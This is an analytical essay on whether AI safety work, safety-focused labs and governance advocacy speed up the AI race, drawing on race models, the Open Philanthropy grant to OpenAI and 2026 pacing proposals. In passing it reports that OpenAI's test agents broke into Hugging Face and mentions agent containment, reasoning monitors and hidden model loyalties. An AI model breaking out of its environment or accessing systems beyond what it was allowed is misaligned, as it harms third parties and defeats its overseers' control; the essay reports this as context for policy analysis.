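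Outsiders sometimes attack the field's achievements with the same argument, that they would have happened anyway. *The AI people have been right a lot* contains the complaint that AI companies would have paid for interpretability research even without a safety movement, because customers don't want a black box. Anyone who defends interpretability against the charge of spillover by saying that the companies would have done it anyway is agreeing with this critic. *When is AI safety research harmful* helps a little by distinguishing highly theoretical work, which plausibly would not happen otherwise and so adds to the total amount of safety research, from empirical work, which has a smaller counterfactual impact. But if nobody else would have had a theoretical researcher's idea, the researcher can't excuse its side effects by saying that someone else would have caused them.

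Habryka made the consistency objection in his argument with Christiano about RLHF. He said that the people who had defended the research to him in earlier years told him their work mattered because it might not happen otherwise, rather than arguing that others would do the same work anyway.

Christiano argues that someone would have developed RLHF eventually but that it was worth having sooner. This is a better position than claiming that the work was both necessary and inevitable. Work on an inevitable discovery still has the effect of making it come earlier, but its side effects come earlier too. If getting a safety method a year earlier does some good, getting a better product a year earlier does some harm, and neither effect is zero just because the discovery was inevitable.

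Christiano's case is strongest if his work gave safety researchers a longer head start than it gave chatbot companies. Suppose that without his work, others would have developed RLHF by the middle of 2023. Safety researchers, who had a basic version in 2017, gained six years. Chatbot companies, which had little use for it until late 2022, gained about half a year. The ratio of the first head start to the second is high when a method is useful for research long before it is useful for business. But the six years were worth much less than they sound because, as Christiano conceded, most of the follow-up research did not work until models were far larger. The ratio also falls as companies get quicker at turning research into products. Companies today would put a new training method to use within weeks, so a safety team that publishes one gives safety researchers a head start of only weeks.

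### What if everyone who is worried left?

One person's departure is a poor test because a large company can absorb it. Karnofsky's thought experiment is a much harder test, since it imagines everyone who shares his worries staying away from AI companies. He told 80,000 Hours that he would expect only a slight slowdown and a worse result overall, because plenty of other people want to win and would take over the investment and much of the talent. He expects the slowdown to come only from losing the people who now work on capabilities for the sake of safety.

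He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, which is a reason to check this argument more carefully. The argument depends on judgments he did not spell out.

Karnofsky's thought experiment avoids the weakness of the individual version because a thousand people who all leave at once can't replace one another. He also says that the acceleration is small, not zero, and that something else outweighs it, so he has roughly estimated the effect instead of setting it aside.

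Suppose that worried people make up 10% of the capabilities workforce and that companies replace only half of them, so the workforce shrinks by 5%. On the crowding estimate discussed earlier, 10% more researchers speed up progress by 3%, so 5% fewer would slow it by about 1.6%. Over ten years, that would delay advanced AI by about two months. If a year's delay removed 2 percentage points of risk, two months would remove about 0.3. On these invented figures, whether Karnofsky is right depends on whether the presence of worried people inside AI companies lowers the risk by more than 0.3 percentage points.

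I find it easy to believe that careful people inside the companies are worth that much, but the comparison also depends on what they would do after leaving. If they all retired, the world would lose their safety work completely. If they became regulators, independent auditors or university researchers, some of that work would continue, and the loss would be smaller than the thought experiment implies.

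Karnofsky mainly disputes the belief that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would like to go slower and each speeds up only because the others do. He thinks this explains very little about AI, because too many of the people involved don't believe in the danger, or don't mind it, and would be delighted to see a competitor leave. He agrees that if companies were in such a dilemma, a person who joined the race would be part of the problem, like someone who litters.

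### Safety work that the companies would have bought

Replaceability also applies to money, where it can be an argument against safety work. In September 2026 an essay on an online forum set out a simple model of what AI companies spend. Safety research has commercial value because it protects the brand and prevents accidents that lead to lawsuits or regulation. A company therefore pays for safety until another dollar spent on it brings in no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. If an outside funder pays for some of the same work, the company no longer needs to, and it puts most of the money it saves into racing.

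As an example, take a company that planned to spend $100 million on safety, including $10 million on a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A foundation pays a university group to build an equally good filter and to publish it. The company uses the free one and has $10 million left over. How much of this stays in safety depends on how quickly returns diminish. If *b* is the rate at which the commercial return on safety spending falls with each extra dollar, and *c* the rate at which the return on capabilities spending falls, a company that keeps the two returns equal will end up with

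*share of the outside money that adds to safety = c / (b + c)*

This formula has the same form as the one for jobs, for much the same reason. If *b* is nine times *c*, the foundation's $10 million adds $1 million to safety and $9 million to capabilities. Capabilities budgets are so large that a few million dollars more hardly lowers the return on them, so *c* is probably small and the displacement nearly complete. The essay therefore estimates that commercially motivated safety work has roughly zero counterfactual impact.

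Publishing the filter is worse, because every company that uses it saves money. Taking a job inside the company is slightly better in this respect, because the company has to pay a salary. But a talented person who takes the job still saves the company the higher cost of hiring someone equally good who does not care about the cause. The essay argues that these savings do not matter very much, given how little companies spend on safety, and that they are a benefit if one trusts the company to use the money well.

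Some kinds of work escape the argument because no company would have bought them:

- Ambitious approaches to alignment that will only be useful for much more capable systems, if they work at all.
- Research aimed at preventing AI takeover that does little to protect current products.
- Methods for verifying that countries are keeping to a treaty on AI.
- Advocacy for regulation, which companies have reasons to resist. They may spend more on lobbying in response, but at least that costs them money.

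In the model's terms, the company already spends nothing on these, so it has nothing to cut when a foundation funds them. This list overlaps with the theoretical work that *When is AI safety research harmful* considers least likely to happen otherwise.

The boundary between the two groups moves over time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI acknowledged in its incident report the following month. The essay argues that AI companies have had much stronger commercial reasons to pay for safety and security since then. If so, a lab could well produce research on keeping agents inside their test environments by itself within a few months, though a foundation might have had to fund the same work in 2024. Funders who last checked before the summer of 2026 should check again what companies are willing to pay for.

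I think the model is right about work that simply replaces a company's own, but misleading about discoveries. The free filter replaced something the company already knew how to buy. Suppose instead that the university group finds a way to monitor an AI system's reasoning at a tenth of the previous cost. Some monitoring that was unprofitable becomes profitable, so a purely commercial company may buy more safety than it would have without the research. It may also spend the savings on capabilities. Which effect is larger depends on how much more monitoring companies want at the lower price. The model leaves this out because it assumes that outside research is equivalent to a gift of money.

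The model also does not help the researcher in the replaceability argument. It supports her claim that the lab would have done the work without her, but in that case she adds no safety benefit, just as she adds no harm. The essay still argues that people who care about catastrophic risk should do safety work inside companies, because they are more likely to notice when a fix merely covers up a problem. This is the asymmetry in the third row of the table, and it needs evidence about particular teams.

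### Taking part

Many people think it is irrelevant whether someone else would have caused the same harm. 80,000 Hours observes that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them. Most moral theories that do not judge acts purely by their consequences forbid harming people even if they would come to the same harm anyway. In an online dispute about Anthropic, one critic said he would ask a company not to build something that might kill him and his friends, whether or not a competitor would otherwise kill them.

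MacAskill's paper has the most developed reply. He defends people who take lucrative but controversial jobs to give the money away, using the example of an engineer at a petrochemical company. Carbon dioxide harms everyone on Earth by a small amount. If the engineer's replacement would have caused at least as much of it, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and those who benefit from her donations are better off. Her situation therefore resembles a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would have died anyway. Williams invented the case to criticise utilitarianism, but he thought the utilitarian answer, that Jim should kill, was probably right.

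Like carbon dioxide emissions, faster AI progress exposes everyone to a little more risk. But the reply that someone else would have taken the job works only if the replacement would have done at least as much harm. If the researcher adds half a job to the industry, part of the acceleration would not have happened without her, and some people are worse off because of her choice. The reply therefore fails in the same circumstances as the economic argument.

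MacAskill's second defence is that it can be right to cause harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect if the good is sufficiently greater. His example is bombing a munitions factory to end a war sooner, which may be permissible even though civilians will die, but not if it would kill 100 people to save 101. This defence suits most safety researchers better, because they foresee some acceleration but don't intend it. To use it, they have to show that the benefit exceeds the harm by a wide margin, so they must estimate the acceleration rather than leave it out of the comparison.

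His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler also ran the factories less efficiently than another owner would have, whereas a safety researcher who makes her employer's models more reliable is helping the employer build a better product.

Another objection is based on integrity. Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and learns that a keener rival will take a job at a weapons factory if he refuses it. MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but thinks that many people have no deep commitment against the careers in question, or have one that depends on a mistake. Someone who became a safety researcher because she fears what AI companies are building does have a deep commitment, so she has to show that staying away would be a mistake. That depends on whether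 her work does more good than harm.

A criticism on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, is that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while harm weighs on them less because they share responsibility for it with many others. The post quotes a Wall Street veteran who asked how much everyone who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give to charity to undo the damage. The answer was more than they had ever made. Each of those bankers could truthfully have said that the bank would have hired someone else. If everyone subtracts the harm a replacement would have done, the harms that individuals acknowledge can add up to almost nothing, even though the industry ruins a great many people.

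In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts a good part of this. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he thinks no company, including his new employer, should be allowed to impose such a risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway, and he warns that people can use this argument in bad faith when they simply want to take part. He says that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever her institution does, so she should expect to do harm at a harmful one. But he thinks a particular person's work can still do good there, and that some people are right to do safety work at institutions that are probably harmful overall.

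Both he and Karnofsky considered whether a different decision theory would favor leaving. Under such a theory, a person considers what would happen if everyone who reasons similarly made the same choice, and can't excuse that choice by saying that one person makes no difference. Both answered that the companies most eager to race do not reason as they do, so their leaving would not be matched by restraint at those companies. That seems right, but thousands of people share the researcher's worries and face similar offers, and under this theory she is choosing for all of them. She then has to count the acceleration they all cause together, and she can assume each would be replaced only if the industry could find that many people at once.

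## Do safety-focused labs make the race worse?

If a researcher's choice represents the choices of thousands of people like her, she is in effect deciding whether safety-focused labs should exist. These companies need employees, investors and donors who worry about AI risk, and people with that worry founded several of them. If the companies made the race fiercer, everyone who strengthened them helped cause that. The funder's two advisers valued the same job at a safety-focused lab at 20 points and −2 points, largely because they disagreed about this issue.

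### Two teams and a trade-off

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

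Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Both choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe, which costs it ε/2.

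The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s = μ / 2e*

When μ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both teams would do better if they both took full precautions, but neither can bring about that outcome alone.

With *n* teams, each wins only 1/*n* of the time, so a team has less to lose by being careless, and *s* falls to μ/*ne*. The risk rises from 50% with two teams to 67% with three and 80% with five. Friendlier relations lower the risk, and two teams take full precautions if *e* is 0.5.

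Knowledge of one another's progress makes the race more dangerous. If everyone knows everything, the leader can afford precautions only in proportion to its lead, so its safety is the lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *e* is 1:

| μ (how much skill matters) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
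|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Extra teams reduce the risk in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Under those conditions, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

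All of these teams have the same motives, whereas a safety-focused lab is supposed to be different. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out that case, but their assumptions are enough to do so. Let one lab take full precautions whatever its rivals do, with μ and *e* at 1 and no information:

| Who is racing | Safety chosen by each ordinary team | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 0.50 | 50% |
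| Three ordinary teams | 0.33 | 67% |
| Two ordinary teams and one careful lab | 0.48 | 50% |
| One ordinary team and one careful lab | 0.82 | 12% |

A careful lab that joins two ordinary teams does almost no harm or good, because it wins only about 4% of the time. If it relaxes its precautions until it wins as often as the others, it becomes a third ordinary team and the risk is 67%. A careful lab that replaces an ordinary team is very valuable, partly because the remaining rival can take more precautions and still win. The effect of a safety-focused lab therefore depends heavily on whether it replaces a competitor or becomes an additional one.

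### What happens when companies can respond

The 2013 model doesn't include time, so it can't represent effects on timelines. It assumes that teams choose their level of safety once, can't copy one another's methods and all agree about the danger. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Later models drop some of these assumptions.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs choosing what share of their computing power to devote to capabilities research. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. When three labs race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capabilities, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A rule that binds all three and maximises their joint payoff would reduce that chance to 6%. If one lab adopts the same slow pace alone, its rivals cut their shares only to 35%, and the risk drops to 57%, which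 is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Risk again rises with the number of competitors, from 53% for two labs to 81% for four or five.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. Gan took the 75% full-speed risk from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the speed he had assumed. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the common rule removes only 21 percentage points. Still, one lab's restraint has some value even in a model built around racing.

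Gan's labs each settle on a constant pace, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. A disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research and institutions improve. The firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are stable, so either could occur.

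*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three zones in a much simpler game, where each of two players is either always safe or always unsafe. When the maximum risk is below about 52%, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Above 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe, and in between, both outcomes are stable. The study also put human players in a two-sided race and, as its title indicates, points to falling behind as the cause of unsafe choices. If so, a safety-focused lab that does well could make its rivals less safe by leaving them behind.

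Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite result from Armstrong's about information. They find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best systems for a while, since a firm can then build a large lead before its rival reacts. The teams in Armstrong's model use what they learn only to decide how many precautions to skip. Real companies can also use it to notice that a competitor is pulling ahead, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide for companies that compete repeatedly.

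### Three companies founded out of worry

Concern about AI risk played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, already thought advanced AI might be extremely dangerous. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, became one of the main funders of AI safety research. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

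OpenAI was founded partly in reaction to that purchase. In a 2015 email that later came out in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. OpenAI's founders also worried about racing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the concern in the company's charter about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In the charter, OpenAI also promised that if a careful project came close to success first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

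Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, in large part because they wanted a company more focused on safety. This was the second time that people who distrusted the leading developers had responded by creating another one. In the race model, each new lab is an additional team. The founders may have hoped to replace an ordinary lab with a careful one, but Google and OpenAI stayed in the race.

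*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, that asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Support for the leading AI companies, and the race dynamics that resulted, was among the most common themes. There was no consensus, though, and the mistakes named also included advocating an unhelpful pause. The sample was small and not representative.

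In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky replied that safety-minded people were the first to notice some of what AI could do, but that others were not far behind. Rob Wiblin suggested that the industry might once have faced a real coordination problem, because in 2019 or 2021 the leaders of all the main labs were anxious about AI and might have slowed down together. Karnofsky partly agreed. He said that if worried people had left the field en masse ten years earlier, they would have slowed AI more than by leaving in 2025, though still only moderately, and that the world would have made little use of the extra time.

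This concession matters more than he suggested. The claim that nobody else will slow down may justify joining Anthropic in 2025, when several large companies were racing regardless, but it is a much weaker defence of founding OpenAI in 2015 or Anthropic in 2021, when there were few competitors and most of their leaders shared the worry.

Anthropic at first tried to limit its effect on the race. In a March 2023 statement of its views, the company said that it generally did not publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude once other companies' products were closer to matching it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT by then, so holding Claude back delayed the chatbot boom by some months at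 most.

Anthropic did not keep to its policy of staying a step behind the frontier. In July 2025 Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that the company should care a lot about winning and staying on the frontier. By 2026 its Claude Fable 5.1 was one of the two best systems in Epoch AI's tests. A donor who supported Anthropic in 2021 believing it would stay a step behind would have badly misjudged its effect on the race.

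### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

The best-documented decision to strengthen a safety-focused lab is a grant that Karnofsky oversaw. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) gives the foundation's reasons for the grant. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, rather than from how OpenAI used the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few leading AI organisations because these could give safety researchers a good place to work, make the subject respectable and shape policy discussions if powerful AI seemed near. It thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk if transformative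 AI arrived within 20 years, and that forecast has held up well.

In its published case for the $30 million grant to OpenAI, its largest in the area, the foundation did not consider whether the money might speed up AI or whether a stronger OpenAI might make Google work faster. It did discuss a related disagreement, about OpenAI's early enthusiasm for distributing AI widely. It also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. People with such close ties to OpenAI were badly placed to notice what the valuation had omitted.

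Some critics objected at once. Others had called the board seat cheap, given how much money OpenAI expected to have. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* uses the same fact to argue that the seat was expensive. If the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the endorsement of people known for worrying about AI.

Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that he did not agree the grant was net negative, though he added that he didn't know. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad, but said it was not the only consideration.

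The most specific assessment comes from an online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. One participant had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI had needed the grant to get started, which is surely right, since it had already been running for more than a year. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its profit-making arm and sought investors before 2019, which would mean the grant delayed OpenAI's commercial turn.

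Another participant answered that research is a gamble and money buys more attempts. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model that attracts a rush of investment. Thirty million dollars then gives a lab with no other funds a 26% chance of producing at least one such model. The same $30 million adds about 10 percentage points for a lab that already has $100 million and almost nothing for one that has $1 billion. OpenAI's first backers had pledged up to $1 billion, but that doesn't mean it had that much to spend. The first participant thought the gamble was a poor description, because he had sat on the board of another AI research company and had seen investors pay for a good story and modest milestones.

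So the money probably did little to speed up or slow down AI. It is harder to judge what the board seat and the endorsement achieved. The same participant said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is difficult to establish what any one director changes. A seat on that board also carried less power than the foundation had reason to expect. Karnofsky left in 2021, and when the board dismissed Altman two years later, most of the staff threatened to quit and he was back within a week.

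### The case for staying at the front

A safety-focused lab can justify its effect on the race only by doing something a university or charity could not. Karnofsky described three such things to 80,000 Hours.

A frontier company can develop safety methods cheap enough for its rivals to copy. In the race model, precautions always slow a company down, but some methods barely do. One example is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks. By selling a leading product with such a filter, a company shows its competitors that customers will accept it. A university can't show them this. The benefit is smaller if the rivals would have adopted such filters anyway.

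A responsible company may also attract researchers who care about safety, which forces rivals to improve to keep their own researchers. This pressure depends on what talented people want. Karnofsky also said that if Anthropic dropped out, its competitors would be pleased partly because they could recruit more people who want to be on the frontier and win. If so, Anthropic attracts researchers through its position in the race as well as its principles, and it has to keep racing to put any pressure on rivals.

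Finally, a frontier developer sees the most capable systems first and can tell the world what they do. Fudenberg and Koh's model makes this argument unusually strong. If companies race because they underestimate the danger, credible evidence that it is high could move them from the zone where only racing is stable to one where pacing is possible. They would not have to reach an agreement or change their values, because better information about their own interests would be enough.

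The clearest case of rivals copying a practice is the safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will then require. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. This order is consistent with a race to the top, but the British government had also been asking companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic probably had more influence on the form of its rivals' documents than on whether they wrote them.

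Competition has since weakened these commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

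That condition almost exactly matches how the leading team behaves in the 2013 model, where its safety depends on the size of its lead. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a lone pause achieves little when rivals carry on, and that a company should not make promises it would be foolish to keep. Gan's numbers only partly support them, since 27% of the benefit of a common rule is still substantial. The change also weakens the argument for having a safety-focused lab. Such a company was partly meant to behave differently from an ordinary competitor when safety and speed conflicted, and they conflict most in a close race.

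Imitation can spread safety frameworks, but it can also weaken them. If Anthropic's rivals copied its policy because having one was respectable, they can just as easily copy the exception.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several companies slowed some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models.

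Amodei published an essay in favour of *pacing the frontier*, or slowing capabilities development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

In July 2025 Karnofsky said he would be embarrassed if it turned out that the industry's leaders secretly wished they could slow down, and very surprised if this were true of Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Fourteen months later Musk publicly endorsed slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh do not name Zuckerberg among the supporters.

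However, an endorsement is easy to give and doesn't guarantee restraint. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. It would be strong evidence against Karnofsky's view if a company gave up a lead because its rivals had agreed to do the same, but no company has done so.

On one reading, safety-focused labs made these events possible. Outsiders had been asking for a slowdown for years, and the 2023 letter did not stop any training runs. The head of a leading company, however, could offer something in exchange. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised to match this, as the news agency ANI reported. A charity could not have started that exchange because it has no frontier systems to open to inspection.

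The opposite reading is that these labs helped create the emergency they now want to manage. OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, was itself founded to make AI safe. Without OpenAI and Anthropic there would have been fewer frontier developers, and in both Armstrong's and Gan's models, adding developers usually raises the risk. The pauses don't show that a safety-focused lab was needed, either. Companies halted work after their own systems had misbehaved, which an ordinary firm might also do to avoid lawsuits and regulation. Self-interest could also explain the essay. Anthropic is now an established company, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect such companies and their profits.

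Both readings can be true, because they concern different decisions. People who helped found or fund these labs between 2010 and 2021 have to weigh the extra competitors against whatever influence the labs later gained. Someone deciding in 2026 whether to join Anthropic faces a race that already exists, so she has to ask whether a slightly stronger Anthropic would make the other labs move faster next year, or make an agreement to slow down more likely. Evidence that the founders made a mistake bears only indirectly on that question.

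The models differ on whether such an agreement would work. Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail because each lab would gain by breaking it. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can pace themselves without government involvement if the danger to their own profits is high enough and they can see what their rivals are doing. In their model, unlike Gan's, labs can punish a rival that speeds up. Independent evaluators would help most if they could tell competitors how advanced a company's unreleased systems are. If they can report only on safeguards, a company could still build a hidden lead while passing every audit.

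## Does governance advocacy make the race worse?

Companies can match one another's pace only if they can see what their rivals are doing, and governments are the obvious bodies to require that disclosure. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government policy playing an important part. Governance advocacy tries to persuade governments to act on AI, through campaigns, research papers, testimony and the placing of experts in public offices. The funder's policy campaign is an example. Her two advisers disagreed about it more than about any other project, because the pessimist expected it to do more harm than good.

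The pessimist could have any of four mechanisms in mind. They depend on different assumptions, so evidence for one is of little use in judging the others.

| Route | Who speeds up | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about powerful AI advertise its value | Any state or investor who hears them | Listeners believe in the power and discount the danger |
| National-security framing makes a rival's progress look like a threat | Both states | Officials would otherwise have been calmer |
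| Export controls and other denial measures push the rival towards self-reliance | The rival | The rival can replace what it lost while that still matters |
| Campaigns provoke opposing lobbies or divide the parties | Companies, which end up with weaker rules | The opposition would not have organised anyway |

A campaign for safety testing could increase interest in AI or provoke opponents into lobbying, even if it never mentions China. A paper that recommends chip controls could do harm in all four ways.

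### Warnings as advertisements

AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that talk of all-powerful machines leads nations to compete for them, and that it helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

American policy debate gives this some support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that three ideas became popular in policy circles after ChatGPT came out: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had discussed the last two at length as reasons for worry, but the conclusion that spread in Washington was that the United States had to build AGI before China.

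Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this conclusion is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their own survival first, a rival that sees itself losing has a motive to attack before the system is ready. The leading state has a motive to skip precautions, and if it builds superintelligence, nobody at home can easily restrain the people who control it. The assumptions that make superintelligence look worth racing for therefore also imply a higher risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy.

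Still, words alone seem to have had little effect on officials. According to the New Yorker, which Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. By 2023, officials could try a chatbot for themselves, and a warning adds little to that. The advertising route probably mattered most when few people outside the field thought about AGI, so it should worry the funder less in 2026.

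### How AI became a contest between two countries

The idea of a race with China took hold in American technology and defence circles in 2017, after the State Council announced that China aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assessed the dangers of race talk separately from those of an actual race. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. They also granted that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states were announcing national ambitions. They suggested looking for ways to describe the technology that would encourage collaboration instead.

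Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposite line in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power. He also argued that it would help safety, because a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to take precautions. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

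In the same year Dario Amodei, the chief executive of a safety-focused lab, proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. A group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to key chips. Authoritarian states could become more democratic and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further that November and recommended racing to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects similar statements from industry and government. OpenAI, for example, has argued that rules on copyrighted training material would make the United States lose the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think the two countries were in a race to AGI at the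 time, despite the rhetoric.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed deterrence as an alternative to the race. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper opposed a Manhattan Project for AI because China would see it as a bid for domination. It predicted that rivals would sabotage any state that sought a monopoly on superintelligence, with methods ranging from cyberattacks on training runs to strikes on data centres. This threat, which the paper called mutual assured AI malfunction, could keep everyone from trying. Less than two months before the paper came out, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war.

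Whether the threat would deter anyone depends on how large the prize looks. Let *V* be what a state expects to gain from winning, *C* what it loses if its rivals sabotage the project, and *p* the chance that the sabotage works. The state holds back only if *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*, which means that

*p > V / (V + C)*

To deter a government, sabotage has to work more than half the time if the gain and the loss are equal, and 91% of the time if the gain is ten times the loss. So persuading governments that the first superintelligence will rule the world makes them harder to deter. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes this objection, arguing that the advantage of going first is so large that each side would launch an unfinished, unsafe system to stop the other from deploying first.

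IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out one premise of the debate, that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. But the threat to China depends on the gap in capabilities, not on who finishes a week earlier, so China has much less reason to resort to sabotage if it stays close behind.

Rob Wiblin described another version of the idea to Karnofsky, in which each side holds back because it suspects the other has planted a hidden loyalty in its models. Karnofsky thought leaders might just as easily take the risk themselves, for fear that their rival was about to.

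### Is there a race?

All of these proposals assume a rival that is trying to win, or soon will be. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer statement of this critique. According to that statement, a race needs two competitors, but the strong version of the race story comes almost entirely from the West, often from people who profit from it, and the actual race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that the story justifies huge investments and lets private companies shape the policies that are supposed to govern them.

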